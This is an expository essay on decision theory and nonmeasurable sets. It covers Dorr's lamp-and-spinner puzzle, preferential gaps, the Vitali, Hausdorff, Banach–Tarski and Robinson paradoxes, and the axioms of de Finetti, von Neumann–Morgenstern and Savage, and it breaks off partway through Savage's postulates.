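# Must Rational Agents Have Complete Preferences When Some Events Are Nonmeasurable?

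## Gambles, complete preferences and events without a measure

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know what each option will bring. In the standard version, expected utility theory, she weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and prefers the option with the highest total. The theory assumes that her preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many philosophers and economists doubt that rationality requires complete preferences, usually because some goods, such as a career in law and a career in poetry, seem too different to rank. A separate, mathematical doubt arises because some sets of points have no length, area or volume. If an agent may bet on such sets, complete preferences would require her to rank bets for which the ordinary method gives no probability.

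Suppose a pointer spins on a disc and stops at a random point on the rim, with equal chances for arcs of equal length. In *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*, Dorr adds a lamp that lights if and only if the pointer stops at a point God has blessed. The blessed points form a nonmeasurable set, which means that it cannot be assigned a length. Now suppose an agent can choose either 50 cents for certain, or a dollar if the lamp lights and nothing if it stays dark. The question is whether a rational agent must either prefer one of these options or be indifferent between them.

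If the blessed points had filled half the rim, the bet would be worth 50 cents on average, and an agent who cares only about average winnings would be indifferent. If they had filled a third, the bet would be worth about 33 cents and she would take the sure money. Without a length, she cannot calculate the average this way. Dorr observes that nothing in the story supports any particular number between 0 and 1, so settling on one looks arbitrary, even slightly irrational. But an agent who settled on 0.4 would still definitely prefer the 50 cents, and showing that she has made a mistake takes further argument.

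### Ties and gaps

A gamble assigns a payoff to every state of the world. In the spinner case, a state is a stopping point, and the sure 50 cents is a gamble with the same payoff in every state. An event is a set of states, and a bet on an event pays a prize if the true state lies in that set and something worse, here nothing, otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) assumes for simplicity that each further unit of payoff is worth the same to the agent and that she neither seeks nor avoids risk as such. This assumption also suits the cents and dollars here.

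The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preference and indifference using one relation, "at least as preferable as". An agent prefers A to B if A is at least as preferable as B for her, but B is not at least as preferable as A. She is indifferent if each is at least as preferable as the other. Her preferences are complete if the relation holds in at least one direction for every pair of options. If it holds in neither direction for some pair, she has what Francis and Gustafsson call a preferential gap in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025).

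An agent with a gap in her preferences can still choose. She may take the 50 cents or the bet, perhaps on a whim, and an onlooker could not tell from that one choice whether she preferred it. Some economists identify preferences with dispositions to choose, so on their view preferences are always complete, because the agent has to end up with something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, which makes a tie different from a gap. The philosopher Mark Kaplan says that an indifferent agent lacks a preference because she has determined that the two options are equally good, while an undecided agent has not determined this.

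A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from a gap. Suppose the agent has no preference between a sure 50 cents and the lamp bet, and the sure sum is then raised to 51 cents. If she was indifferent, she now prefers the money, because 51 cents is better than 50 and 50 is exactly as good as the bet. If she had a gap, she may still have no preference at 51 cents, and none at 60 or at 40 either. The literature calls such an improvement a sweetening, which Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines as a change that makes an option certainly superior in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

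*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) proves that the test's inference to a gap is valid exactly when the agent's preferences among the three options meet one condition: if she prefers x⁺ to x and is indifferent between x and y, she prefers x⁺ to y. Someone could violate this condition by preferring 51 cents to 50 while being indifferent between the bet and either sum, yet her preferences would be complete and contain no cycles. If the extra cent does produce a preference, that does not prove that the agent was indifferent before, because a gap may be narrow.

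Francis and Gustafsson illustrate gaps in preferences with the choice between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet, where adding a dollar to either salary doesn't make the agent prefer that career. This gap comes from the outcomes, since the agent has no exact rate for trading pay against fulfilment. The outcomes of the lamp bet are a dollar and nothing, which anyone who likes money can rank. Any gap between the bet and the 50 cents must therefore come from the agent's opinion about how likely the lamp is to light.

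### From bets to likelihoods

An agent who wants a prize would rather have it depend on the more likely event. Following the statistician Leonard Savage, Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, uses this idea to define opinions about likelihood in terms of preferences between bets. Given an outcome b that is better than an outcome w, the agent regards event X as at least as likely as event Y if she finds the bet "b if X, otherwise w" at least as preferable as the bet "b if Y, otherwise w". The resulting relation is a comparative probability, which specifies which events are at least as likely as others without assuming any numbers.

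The definition makes sense only if the size of the prize does not matter. If an agent prefers betting on X to betting on Y when the prize is one dollar, but reverses her preference when it is two dollars, she has no stable opinion for the bets to reveal. Neth rules out such preferences with an axiom. The agent must also prefer some outcome to another, since someone who is indifferent to everything may have opinions about likelihood that no bet can reveal.

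If an agent's preferences are complete over all gambles, she can compare any two events by likelihood, a property called totality. Let X and Y be any two sets of states. The bets on X and on Y for a dollar are both gambles, so she finds one at least as preferable as the other. By the definition, she then regards X as at least as likely as Y, or Y as at least as likely as X. It follows that if she cannot compare even one pair of events, she has a preferential gap between the two bets on them.

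The opening case fits this pattern after a small change. Suppose the agent is indifferent between 50 cents and a bet that pays a dollar on the right half of the rim, and her preferences are transitive (if A is at least as preferable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferable as C). If she ranks the lamp bet against the 50 cents, she ranks it the same way against the bet on the right half, and if she doesn't rank it against one, she doesn't rank it against the other. She must therefore rank the offer if and only if she must judge the blessed set more likely than half the rim, less likely, or equally likely.

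Totality does not imply completeness. An agent who can compare all events may still leave gambles with three or more different prizes unranked, and Neth's own axioms require completeness only among bets that share the same two prizes. Totality also does not imply the other properties of probability. Thong (2023) singles out two rules for the relation "at most as probable as", transitivity and additivity of comparisons. Additivity means that if an event C overlaps neither A nor B, then A is at most as probable as B exactly when "A or C" is at most as probable as "B or C". Even a relation that satisfies totality and both rules need not correspond to any assignment of numerical probabilities.

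A well-known pattern of choice described by Daniel Ellsberg casts doubt on the definition. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". The definition implies that they consider red likelier than blue and "blue or green" likelier than "red or green", even though the second comparison only adds green to both sides of the first. Goodsell and Nebel, in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, think it strange to explain these preferences by likelihood alone. Such people may have no view on whether red is likelier than blue and just prefer to bet at known odds.

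An agent could treat the lamp in the same way. She might prefer a dollar on half the rim to a dollar on the lamp's lighting, and also to a dollar on its staying dark, because she dislikes bets whose odds nobody can tell her. If her preferences are complete, the relation defined from them is still total. But both the blessed set and the rest of the rim would rank below half the rim, and it is doubtful that this ranking describes what she believes. To infer her beliefs from her bets, we have to assume that, when the prizes are fixed, she cares only about how likely she is to win.

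### Sets without a length

A measure assigns sizes to sets. Let the whole rim have length 1, so that a quarter of it has measure 1/4 and a single point has measure 0. Finite additivity is the requirement that if finitely many sets do not overlap, the measure of their union is the sum of their measures. Countable additivity extends this to an endless list of sets. For example, arcs of length 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, laid end to end, have total length 1.

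Finite and countable additivity are also conditions on probabilities, and countable additivity is the stronger. Suppose a lottery over the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on gives each number probability 0 and the set of them all probability 1. Finite additivity allows this because it only covers sums of finitely many probabilities, whereas countable additivity would require the infinitely many zeros to add up to 1. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent's probabilities must be countably additive. Neth notes that Savage and Bruno de Finetti thought finite additivity was enough, but many theorems about agents converging on the same opinion after sharing evidence require countable additivity. If even finitely additive probabilities cannot meet some demand, an agent cannot solve the problem by giving up countable additivity.

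Li (2025) explains in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?* that if events on a fair spinner are equally likely whenever they differ only by a rotation, each arc must have a probability equal to its share of the rim. With countable additivity, the same holds for every set of points that has a length in the technical sense, however scattered the points are.

Trying to measure a set from outside and from inside shows what that sense is. The set can be covered by a finite or infinite list of arcs, whose lengths are then added up. The outer measure is the greatest number that no such total falls below. The inner measure is 1 minus the outer measure of everything outside the set, which equals the largest measure of any measurable set inside it. When the outer and inner measures are equal, the set is measurable and that value is its measure.

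Consider the set of points whose distance from the top of the rim, measured in full turns, is a ratio of whole numbers. This set has measure 0, even though one of its points lies between any two points of the rim. Its points can be arranged in a list, so we can cover the first with an arc of length 1/200, the second with 1/400, the third with 1/800, halving each time. The arc lengths add up to 1/100, and starting with a smaller arc brings the total as close to 0 as we like. The outer measure is therefore 0, and the inner measure cannot exceed it, so it is 0 too.

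Dorr's blessed set has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, the widest possible gap. Every measurable set inside it has measure 0, and every measurable set that contains it has measure 1. The same is true of the set of unblessed points. Lengths therefore don't narrow the chance that the lamp lights beyond the range from 0 to 1.

Other nonmeasurable events are less extreme. One example is the set of all the points in the upper right quarter of the rim together with the blessed points in the lower right quarter. Its inner measure is 1/4 and its outer measure is 1/2. A dollar bet on this set should be at least as good as a dollar bet on the upper right quarter, and no better than one on the right half. An agent who goes by average winnings can therefore choose the bet over a sure 20 cents and a sure 60 cents over the bet. Lengths leave her without guidance only when the sure amount is between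 25 and 50 cents. This reasoning assumes that a set is at least as likely as any of its subsets. Goodsell and Nebel find this principle overwhelmingly plausible and use it to argue against theorists who refuse to compare nonmeasurable events with anything.

Nobody can draw the blessed set or give a rule for finding its members. Proofs that such sets exist sort the points of the rim into infinitely many families and use the axiom of choice to select one point from each. This axiom states that for any collection of nonempty sets, however large, there is a way to select one member from each. Blass and Kulshreshtha (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice*, retell Bertrand Russell's illustration, in which a rich man owns infinitely many pairs of shoes and infinitely many pairs of socks. He can select the left shoe from each pair without the axiom. The socks in a pair are indistinguishable,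 so no rule picks one from every pair, and only the axiom guarantees that a selection exists. The standard axioms of set theory are called ZF without the axiom of choice and ZFC with it, and ZFC is the usual foundation of mathematics.

### Possible, permitted, required

Preferences are complete or incomplete relative to a set of options. Many treatments of probability admit only measurable sets as events. An agent who follows them can rank every bet on the spinner by length, and the lamp bet is not among her options. The puzzle requires a universal domain, in which every set of states is an event and every assignment of prizes to states is a gamble to be ranked. Li defends an agent who leaves out nonmeasurable sets and assigns them no probability. Her preferences may be complete over the gambles she recognises but incomplete over all gambles.

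If the domain is universal, one question is whether complete preferences are possible, meaning that at least one complete ranking of all gambles satisfies every other demand of rationality. This is a matter for proof, and the answer depends on what the demands are. Natural candidates are transitivity, additivity of comparisons, and the condition that a bet on a set is exactly as good as a bet on the same set rotated. A proof that no complete ranking satisfies all the demands would not by itself favour gaps in preferences, because someone could keep completeness and reject the rotation condition.

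A complete ranking can exist and still be unreasonable to hold, so whether complete preferences are permitted is a separate question. Kaplan thinks they are sometimes unreasonable, because an agent with complete preferences has a determinate probability for every hypothesis and, when she has little evidence, claims more than it supports. Isaacs, Hajek and Hawthorne, in *Non-Measurability, Imprecise Credences, and Imprecise Chances*, argue that nonmeasurable propositions cannot receive precise probabilities but can receive imprecise ones, which represent an opinion by a range of values. Dorr takes them to conclude that imprecise opinions are sometimes rationally permissible, which is weaker than Kaplan's claim and does not by itself show that the agent who settled on 0.4 is unreasonable.

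Requiring complete preferences is stronger still, because it makes every gap a fault. Gustafsson defends such requirements by looking for a situation in which an otherwise rational agent who violates one ends up paying for something she could have kept for free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers reject the requirement on principle because they think rationality governs the judgments an agent makes and does not oblige her to make more of them. Most decision theorists prefer a compromise that goes back to Richard Jeffrey, which allows gaps provided that the agent could fill them all without breaking any other rule. But if no complete ranking of all gambles obeys the other rules, no agent can meet Jeffrey's condition, and it fails along with completeness itself.

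## Paradoxical sets and the limits of probability, 1905–1947

If an agent had a probability for every set of states, she could rank all bets by their chances of winning, and her preferences among bets would be complete. Between 1905 and 1947 mathematicians worked out when such a probability can exist. They were studying length, area and volume, but their theorems also apply to a probability that gives a set and all its rotations the same value, because such a probability behaves like a measure of size.

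### Vitali's set on the circle

Henri Lebesgue developed the theory of measurable sets around the turn of the twentieth century, and in 1905 Giuseppe Vitali constructed a nonmeasurable set. *How Good Is Lebesgue Measure?* (Ciesielski 1989) presents the proof for the real line. The proof is slightly simpler on the rim of a spinner, because a set shifted past the end wraps around to the start.

Let the rim have length 1. Two points belong to the same family if the length of the arc between them is a ratio of whole numbers. Points 1/4 or 3/7 apart are in the same family, but points 1/√2 apart are not. Every point belongs to exactly one family. By the axiom of choice, there is a set V that contains exactly one point from each family.

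Rotating V by each fraction of a turn from 0 up to, but not including, 1 produces a copy of V for each fraction. The fractions form an infinite list, so the copies do too. No two copies overlap. If a point lay in the copies for two different fractions p and q, it would come from two members of V that are p − q of a turn apart. Those members would be different points of one family, but V has only one point from each family. Together, the copies cover the whole rim, because every point on it is a fraction of a turn away from its family's member in V.

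So countably many rotated copies of V fill the rim exactly once. If probability is symmetric, they all have the same probability p. If it is also countably additive, then p + p + p + … must equal 1. But the sum is 0 if p is 0, and infinite if p is positive. V therefore has no probability that meets both conditions. Ciesielski points out that this argument does not depend on how Lebesgue defined his measure, so no other countably additive measure that is unchanged by motions can assign a value to V.

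Some other nonmeasurable sets are easier to accommodate. In 1936 Edward Szpilrajn extended Lebesgue measure to further sets while keeping it countably additive and unaffected by motions. Wacław Sierpiński then asked whether any such extension was the largest possible. In 1982 Ciesielski and Andrzej Pelc proved that, in spaces of every dimension, each can be extended further. An agent who admits only events with a symmetric, countably additive probability can therefore always admit more. Ciesielski still considers Lebesgue's collection the natural place to stop, because it includes every set that classical analysis constructs without the axiom of choice. Lebesgue had reservations about Vitali's use of the axiom, and Robert Solovay later described a model of set theory without it in which every set of points is measurable.

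### Why finite additivity is enough on the circle

If the agent requires only finite additivity, any n copies of V have a total probability of np, which cannot exceed 1 however large n is, so p must be 0. This is no longer a contradiction, because she can give every copy probability 0 and the whole rim probability 1, as in the lottery over the whole numbers. If she only had to match the lengths of measurable sets, she could give V any probability from 0 up to its outer measure, which is positive because V would otherwise be measurable. Symmetry and finite additivity together require probability 0, so a dollar bet on V is worth nothing to her.

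In 1923, Stefan Banach proved that length on the line and area on the plane can be extended to all sets if we require only finite additivity, and that moving a set rigidly still doesn't change its measure. The result for the line also applies to the rim. If we cut the rim open and lay it along the interval from 0 to 1, a rotation slides one part of a set to the right and the other part to the left, and neither slide changes the part's measure. So no set on the rim, however complicated, rules out a finitely additive measure that rotations leave unchanged.

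We can construct such a probability by averaging. We choose a starting point and a rotation r, and mark the n points that r reaches after 0, 1, 2, …, n − 1 steps. The score of any set X is the share of these points that lie in X. Scores are finitely additive, and rotating X by r changes its score by at most 1/n, because it has the same effect as dropping a point from one end of the list and adding one at the other. This change vanishes as n grows. Some sets' scores do not converge, but a form of the axiom of choice supplies limiting values for all sets at once. For a second rotation t, we average over a square grid of points, each reached by some number of r-steps and some number of t-steps. Rotating X by r or t then changes its score only through points at the edge of the grid, whose share also vanishes as the grid grows. The same method works for any finite number of rotations, which implies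 the result for all rotations.

An agent facing the spinner can therefore have complete preferences over bets on every set of stopping points while respecting symmetry and finite additivity, giving up only countable additivity. Countable additivity is disputed, so *Consequences of Assigning Non-Measurable Sets Imprecise Probabilities* (Thong 2023) uses a solid cube as its main example instead of a spinner. In three dimensions, finite additivity is enough to produce the contradiction.

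### The sphere and the ball

Goodsell and Nebel imagine an emitter at the centre of a hollow sphere that sends out one particle in a random direction. The particle hits a point on the surface. An event is now a set of landing points, and symmetry applies to all rotations of the sphere.

Felix Hausdorff showed in 1914 that no finitely additive probability on all these events is symmetric. Dougherty (1999) explains in *Solutions to congruences using sets with the property of Baire* that Hausdorff removed a countable set of points from the sphere and divided the rest into three pieces, X, Y and Z. Any two of the pieces are rotations of each other, but Z is also a rotation of X and Y combined. The removed set has probability 0 by the same argument as V, because repeating a certain rotation produces infinitely many copies of it that don't overlap. X, Y and Z must then each have probability 1/3,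 but Z must also have the same probability as X and Y combined, which is 2/3.

Banach and Alfred Tarski turned this into a statement about solid bodies in 1924. They proved that a ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that, after shifts and rotations, form two balls of the original size. More generally, any bounded body that contains a ball can be rearranged into any other such body, so a pea could be rearranged into a ball the size of the Sun. No one could cut a physical object this way, because some of the pieces have no defined volume.

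Historians disagree slightly about how much credit Hausdorff deserves for the doubling theorem. Wahlberg (2022), in *The Banach-Tarski Paradox*, argues that Hausdorff had already published an equivalent theorem, and that Banach and Tarski credited him only with an intermediate step. Shapiro (2015), in *Paradoxical Decompositions*, says that Hausdorff proved slightly less than the theorem that now bears his name, but enough to rule out the symmetric probability. Straffelini and Zambanini (2025), in *Minimal Banach-Tarski decompositions*, say that Banach and Tarski hoped to discredit the axiom of choice. Most mathematicians kept the axiom and came to regard the theorem as merely counterintuitive.

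Thong derives a contradiction for probability from the doubling of the ball, using only finite sums. Suppose a random process picks a point from a cubic box of volume 1, and every event keeps its probability when we move it rigidly within the box. Take a ball small enough for two copies of it to fit inside. Rearranging the ball's pieces into two copies preserves their total probability, so the ball's probability equals twice itself and must be 0. A cube inside the ball with edge 1/k, for some whole number k, then has probability 0 too. Since k³ copies of this cube fill the box, the box has probability 0 instead of 1.

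### How two rotations produce the paradox

The trouble comes from two rotations, s and t, around different axes. Shapiro uses turns of roughly 53 degrees (the angle whose sine is 4/5), one around a vertical axis and the other around a horizontal axis. The reverse turns are s⁻¹ and t⁻¹. A sequence of turns is a word in these four letters, such as s t t s⁻¹, where the rightmost turn comes first. If a letter is next to its reverse, the two cancel and we delete them.

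The two rotations are independent in the sense that no word that is still nonempty after all cancellations returns the whole sphere to its starting position. Shapiro proves this by arithmetic. The matrices for s and t contain the fractions 3/5 and 4/5, so multiplying each matrix by 5 gives whole numbers. If such a word of n letters did return the sphere to its starting position, the product of its n whole-number matrices would have only entries divisible by 5. Shapiro shows that this never happens.

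Putting an s in front of every word that begins with s⁻¹ cancels the s⁻¹. The results are all the words that do not begin with s, namely the empty word and those beginning with s⁻¹, t or t⁻¹. One extra turn has therefore changed roughly a quarter of the words into roughly three quarters of them. The same works with t in place of s.

To transfer this to the sphere, we sort its points into families, as Vitali did, but put two points in the same family if some word carries one to the other. By the axiom of choice, there is a set with one representative from each family. Every other point has an address, which is the word that leads to it from its representative, and we can sort points by the first letter of their address. Turning the sphere by s puts an s in front of every address.

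Some points have more than one address, because every rotation fixes two points of the sphere, its poles. There are only countably many words, so only countably many points belong to families that contain poles. The lecture notes *Banach-Tarski Theorem* set these points aside and later absorb them with one more rotation. Straffelini and Zambanini sort them directly. For each such family, they take a shortest nonempty word that fixes some member, use that member as the representative, and exclude addresses with certain endings, so that every point has exactly one address again.

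In 1929 John von Neumann traced the difference between the circle and the sphere to their groups of motions. A group of motions is a collection of motions that contains the reverse of each one and the result of performing any two in succession. Mathematicians now call a group amenable if there is a finitely additive probability on all sets of its motions such that a set's probability stays the same when we follow every motion in the set by the same further motion from the group. If a group is amenable, we can define a symmetric probability on whatever it moves by fixing a point and letting the probability of a set X be the probability of the motions that carry the point into X. Tarski proved in 1938, as Shapiro reports, that every group either is amenable or can be doubled the way the words in s and t can, but never both.

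The averaging method works on the circle because rotations of a circle give the same result in either order. In a grid of n² combinations of two such rotations, one further turn moves only n combinations off the grid, a share that shrinks as n grows. On the sphere the order matters, and the number of words grows much faster. There are 118,097 words of at most ten letters, and putting an s in front of each makes 59,049 of them too long for the list. This share remains at least half for longer lists.

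### Robinson's four pieces

Banach and Tarski did not say how many pieces they needed. Von Neumann claimed that nine were enough for the ball, and Sierpiński reduced the number to eight in 1945. Robinson (1947), in *On the decomposition of spheres*, proved that the minimum is five for the solid ball, where one piece can be a single point, and four for its surface. With fewer than four pieces, one of the two new surfaces would consist of a single piece. That piece would have to be the whole original surface, since rotation cannot enlarge it, and nothing would be left for the other copy.

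Robinson's four pieces A, B, C and D cover the sphere without overlapping, and they satisfy two conditions:

- B is a rotation of B∪C∪D.
- C is a rotation of A∪B∪C.

Setting aside the points with several addresses, we sort the rest by the first letter of their addresses. Those beginning with s go in A, those with s⁻¹ in B, those with t⁻¹ in C, and those with t in D. We also put points whose address is the empty word in A, and move points whose addresses are s⁻¹, s⁻¹s⁻¹ or any longer string of s⁻¹ from B to A. Turning B by s then produces everything outside A, and turning C by t produces everything outside D.

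Unlike Hausdorff, Robinson did not have to leave out any points of the sphere. Hausdorff's Z is a rotation of all the other points he kept, but on the complete sphere no set can be a rotation of its complement. A rotation leaves its poles fixed, so a pole in the set would also have to lie outside it. Robinson showed that the sphere can be divided to satisfy any list of requirements that certain pieces be rotations of others, unless the list implies that a set is a rotation of its complement.

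The contradiction for probability now takes a few lines. Let P be a finitely additive and symmetric probability on all subsets of the sphere. Since B is a rotation of B∪C∪D,

P(B) = P(B) + P(C) + P(D),

so P(C) + P(D) = 0. Since C is a rotation of A∪B∪C,

P(C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C),

so P(A) + P(B) = 0. The four pieces make up the sphere, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.

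The same conflict appears in the prices of bets. Suppose a ticket on a set pays a dollar if the particle lands there, and the agent prices tickets by their average winnings. If she considers the emitter fair, she must give tickets on B and B∪C∪D the same price. But the ticket on B∪C∪D wins whenever the ticket on B does, and also when the particle lands in C or D, so she must consider a ticket on C∪D worthless. By the same reasoning about C and A∪B∪C, she must also consider a ticket on A∪B worthless.

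She could accept one of these conclusions, since a possible event can have probability 0, as landing on a particular point does. But she cannot accept both, because the particle is certain to land in either A∪B or C∪D, so the two worthless tickets together guarantee her a dollar. Goodsell and Nebel have since used Robinson's pieces to derive conflicts without numerical probabilities.

### Countable additivity without symmetry

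Thong notes that it is still easy to give every set a probability, including Vitali's and Robinson's, if we don't care about symmetry. We can pick one point and give probability 1 to every set that contains it and 0 to every other set. This probability is even countably additive, and it would suit someone who is certain exactly where the particle will land. For an agent without such knowledge, a modest demand is that each single point have probability 0.

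In 1929, Banach and Kazimierz Kuratowski dropped the requirement that sets keep their probability when they move. They asked whether a countably additive probability could then cover all subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 and give each point probability 0. They showed that it cannot if the continuum hypothesis is true.

The continuum hypothesis is Georg Cantor's conjecture that every infinite set of points on a line either is countable, meaning that its members can be arranged in a list, or can be paired off one to one with the whole line. The whole numbers and the fractions are countable, but no list contains all the points of a line, so the conjecture is that no set has a size between these two. The standard axioms of set theory, including the axiom of choice, neither prove nor refute it.

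Bartoszyński and Halbeisen (2001) set out the proof in *On a Theorem of Banach and Kuratowski and K-Lusin Sets*. Under the continuum hypothesis, there is an infinite table of sets with two properties. Each row divides the whole interval into countably many non-overlapping cells. Wherever we place a cutoff in each row, only countably many points lie before the cutoff in all the rows.

Suppose a countably additive probability covered all these sets and gave each point 0. In the top row, we could place the cutoff far enough along that the cells beyond it had a total probability of at most 1/4. We could keep that total to at most 1/8 in the next row, 1/16 in the row after that, and so on. The cells beyond the cutoffs would then have a combined probability of at most 1/2, so the remaining points would have probability at least 1/2. But there are only countably many remaining points, each with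 probability 0, so by countable additivity their total probability is 0.

The continuum hypothesis allows us to build the table. A point's position in the table is a sequence of whole numbers giving its cell in each row, and a choice of cutoffs is also such a sequence. Under the hypothesis, we can order all the sequences of cutoffs so that each has only countably many before it, and pair each point of the interval with a place in this order. We then choose each point's position so that, for every sequence of cutoffs up to the point's place, its cell number exceeds the cutoff in at least one row. Any sequence of cutoffs can therefore capture only points with earlier places, of which there are only countably many.

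Stanisław Ulam reached the same conclusion by a different argument in 1930. He proved that no such probability exists on any set of the smallest uncountable size, which is the size of the line if the continuum hypothesis holds. Ciesielski explains that even if the hypothesis fails, such a probability on the line would imply the existence of an infinite size so large that the standard axioms cannot prove it exists. An agent who insists on countable additivity therefore cannot expect to assign a probability to every event just by giving up symmetry. A finitely additive probability that gives up symmetry for some sets conflicts with none of these theorems.

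In each row of the table, no probability on all subsets of the space can meet all the conditions, given the axiom of choice.

| Theorem | Space | Additivity | Symmetry | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitali (1905) | Circle | Countable | Under rotations | None |
| Hausdorff (1914) | Sphere | Finite | Under rotations | None |
| Banach–Tarski (1924) | Solid box | Finite | Under all rigid motions | None |
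| Banach–Kuratowski (1929) and Ulam (1930) | Interval | Countable | Not required | Each point has probability 0; the continuum hypothesis |
| Robinson (1947) | Sphere | Finite | Under rotations | None |

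## Completeness becomes an axiom of rational choice, 1931–1972

The theorems of Vitali, Hausdorff and Robinson limit the properties a measure can have, so they constrain a rational agent only if her opinions must behave like a measure on every set. Bruno de Finetti, around 1930, and Leonard Savage, in 1954, started from an agent's comparisons and bets and gave the standard arguments that rational opinions behave like finitely additive probabilities.

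### De Finetti's comparisons and bets

De Finetti worked out his theory at the Central Institute of Statistics in Rome, which he left in 1931 to become an actuary in Trieste. He held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, an unpopular view in Italy. According to *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996), a colleague recalled that raising subjective or finitely additive probabilities with the eminent probabilist Francesco Cantelli was like pulling a tiger's tail.

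Villegas (1964), in *On Qualitative Probability σ-Algebras*, credits de Finetti with the first clear axioms for comparative probability. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, lists four. The first already includes totality, since it requires that the agent can compare any two events and does so transitively. The others are that no event is less likely than the impossible one, that the certain event is likelier than the impossible one, and that comparisons are additive.

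These axioms do not guarantee numerical probabilities. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with only five states. Number the states 1 to 5, and suppose that the agent considers

- {1, 3} likelier than {4},
- {1, 4} likelier than {2, 3},
- {3, 4} likelier than {1, 5},
- {2, 5} likelier than {1, 3, 4}.

These judgments fit into a total ranking that satisfies all four axioms. But the events on the left contain states 1, 3 and 4 twice and states 2 and 5 once, and so do the events on the right. No probabilities can match the ranking, because both sides would have the same total, while the judgments require the left side to be larger. De Finetti avoided such cases by also assuming that, for every whole number n, the agent can divide the states into n equally likely events, which serve as units for measuring the probability of other events.

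De Finetti also defined probabilities directly through bets. For each event in some set, the agent names a price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. An opponent then decides how many of each ticket the agent buys or sells at those prices. Her prices are coherent if no finite combination of trades makes her lose money in every state.

Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and she prices a ticket on A at 30 cents, one on B at 30 cents, and one on "A or B" at 70 cents. The opponent sells her a ticket on "A or B" for 70 cents and buys a ticket on each of A and B from her for a total of 60 cents. Whatever happens, her ticket pays exactly what she owes on the other two, so she loses 10 cents. De Finetti proved that prices for events are coherent exactly when they form a finitely additive probability.

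The proof does not extend to countable additivity because the opponent may combine only finitely many bets. In the lottery over the whole numbers, a ticket on any single number is worth nothing to the agent, so she would give one away. If she gave away a ticket on every number, she would owe a dollar whichever number came up. Liu reports the usual defence, that nobody can place infinitely many bets, and finds it odd in a theory that already assumes agents have unlimited powers of logic.

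### Extending prices to every gamble

An agent who has coherent prices for some gambles can always find coherent prices for the rest. De Finetti proved this for events in 1930, and the result extends to all bounded gambles, meaning those whose payoffs stay between two fixed limits. Pruss (2013) thinks Alfred Tarski proved it first, and gives an everyday example in *The Axiom of Choice gives and takes away probabilities*. Someone who has probabilities for brown and non-brown eyes can later divide non-brown into blue, green and other colours, and spread its probability over them.

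The proof adds one gamble at a time. For example, one event consists of the upper right quarter of the spinner's rim and the blessed points in the lower right quarter. If the agent sold a dollar ticket on this event for less than 25 cents, an opponent could buy it and sell her a ticket on the upper right quarter for 25 cents, leaving her with a sure loss. If she priced it above 50 cents, the opponent could sell it to her and buy a ticket on the right half from her for 50 cents, again leaving her with a sure loss. Any price from 25 to 50 cents is coherent.

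The same rule holds for any new gamble. Its price must be at least as high as that of any combination of already priced gambles that never pays more than it does, and at most as high as that of any combination that never pays less. Because the old prices are coherent, the lower limit never exceeds the upper limit, so some price is always available. The agent adds one such price to her list and moves on to another gamble. To cover infinitely many gambles without a rule for choosing the prices, the proof uses a weaker form of the axiom of choice.

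So an agent can have complete and coherent preferences over bets on nonmeasurable sets, but the theorem does not determine which preferences she should have. If she prices the mixed event at 40 cents, for example, coherence requires her to charge 35 cents for the upper right quarter together with the unblessed points of the lower right quarter, because the two tickets pay a total of 75 cents on average. But prices of 30 and 45 cents would be just as coherent. For the lamp bet, every price from zero to a dollar is coherent. The extension need not preserve symmetry, and Pruss notes that in three dimensions it cannot, because of the Banach–Tarski paradox.

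### Lotteries with known probabilities

In their 1944 book on the theory of games, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made completeness an axiom about options of every kind. Their options are lotteries that give each prize a stated probability, so the question of which events have probabilities does not arise. They also assume transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportions does not change which is better. Continuity means that if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second.

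Suppose an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. By continuity, some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent who satisfies the axioms chooses as if she were maximising average value on such a scale, which they called utility.

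Completeness ensures that this measurement has a single result. As the chance of Cardiff rises, the agent switches from preferring Bangkok to preferring the lottery, and in between she can only be indifferent. If her preferences could have gaps, she might prefer Bangkok when the chance is below 60%, prefer the lottery when it is above 80%, and in between neither prefer one nor be indifferent. No single number would then describe how much she values Bangkok. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted that a person can always decide between all alternatives.

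### Savage's postulates

In most real decisions, nobody states the probabilities. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar result in 1926 but did not give a full proof.

In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Each act has one consequence if the egg is good and another if it is rotten, and Savage defines an act as this assignment of consequences to states. The agent must rank every possible assignment, and every set of states counts as an event. If the states are the stopping points of a spinner, the agent must therefore rank bets on Vitali's set.

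In plain words, the postulates are:

- P1: Of any two acts, at least one is not preferred to the other. If f is not preferred to g, and g is not preferred to h, then f is not preferred to h.
- P2: If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the preference between them depends only on their consequences inside it.
- P3: Learning that an event has happened does not change preferences among consequences, unless the agent had considered the event virtually impossible.
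- P4: Which of two events the agent would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: The agent prefers some consequence to some other.
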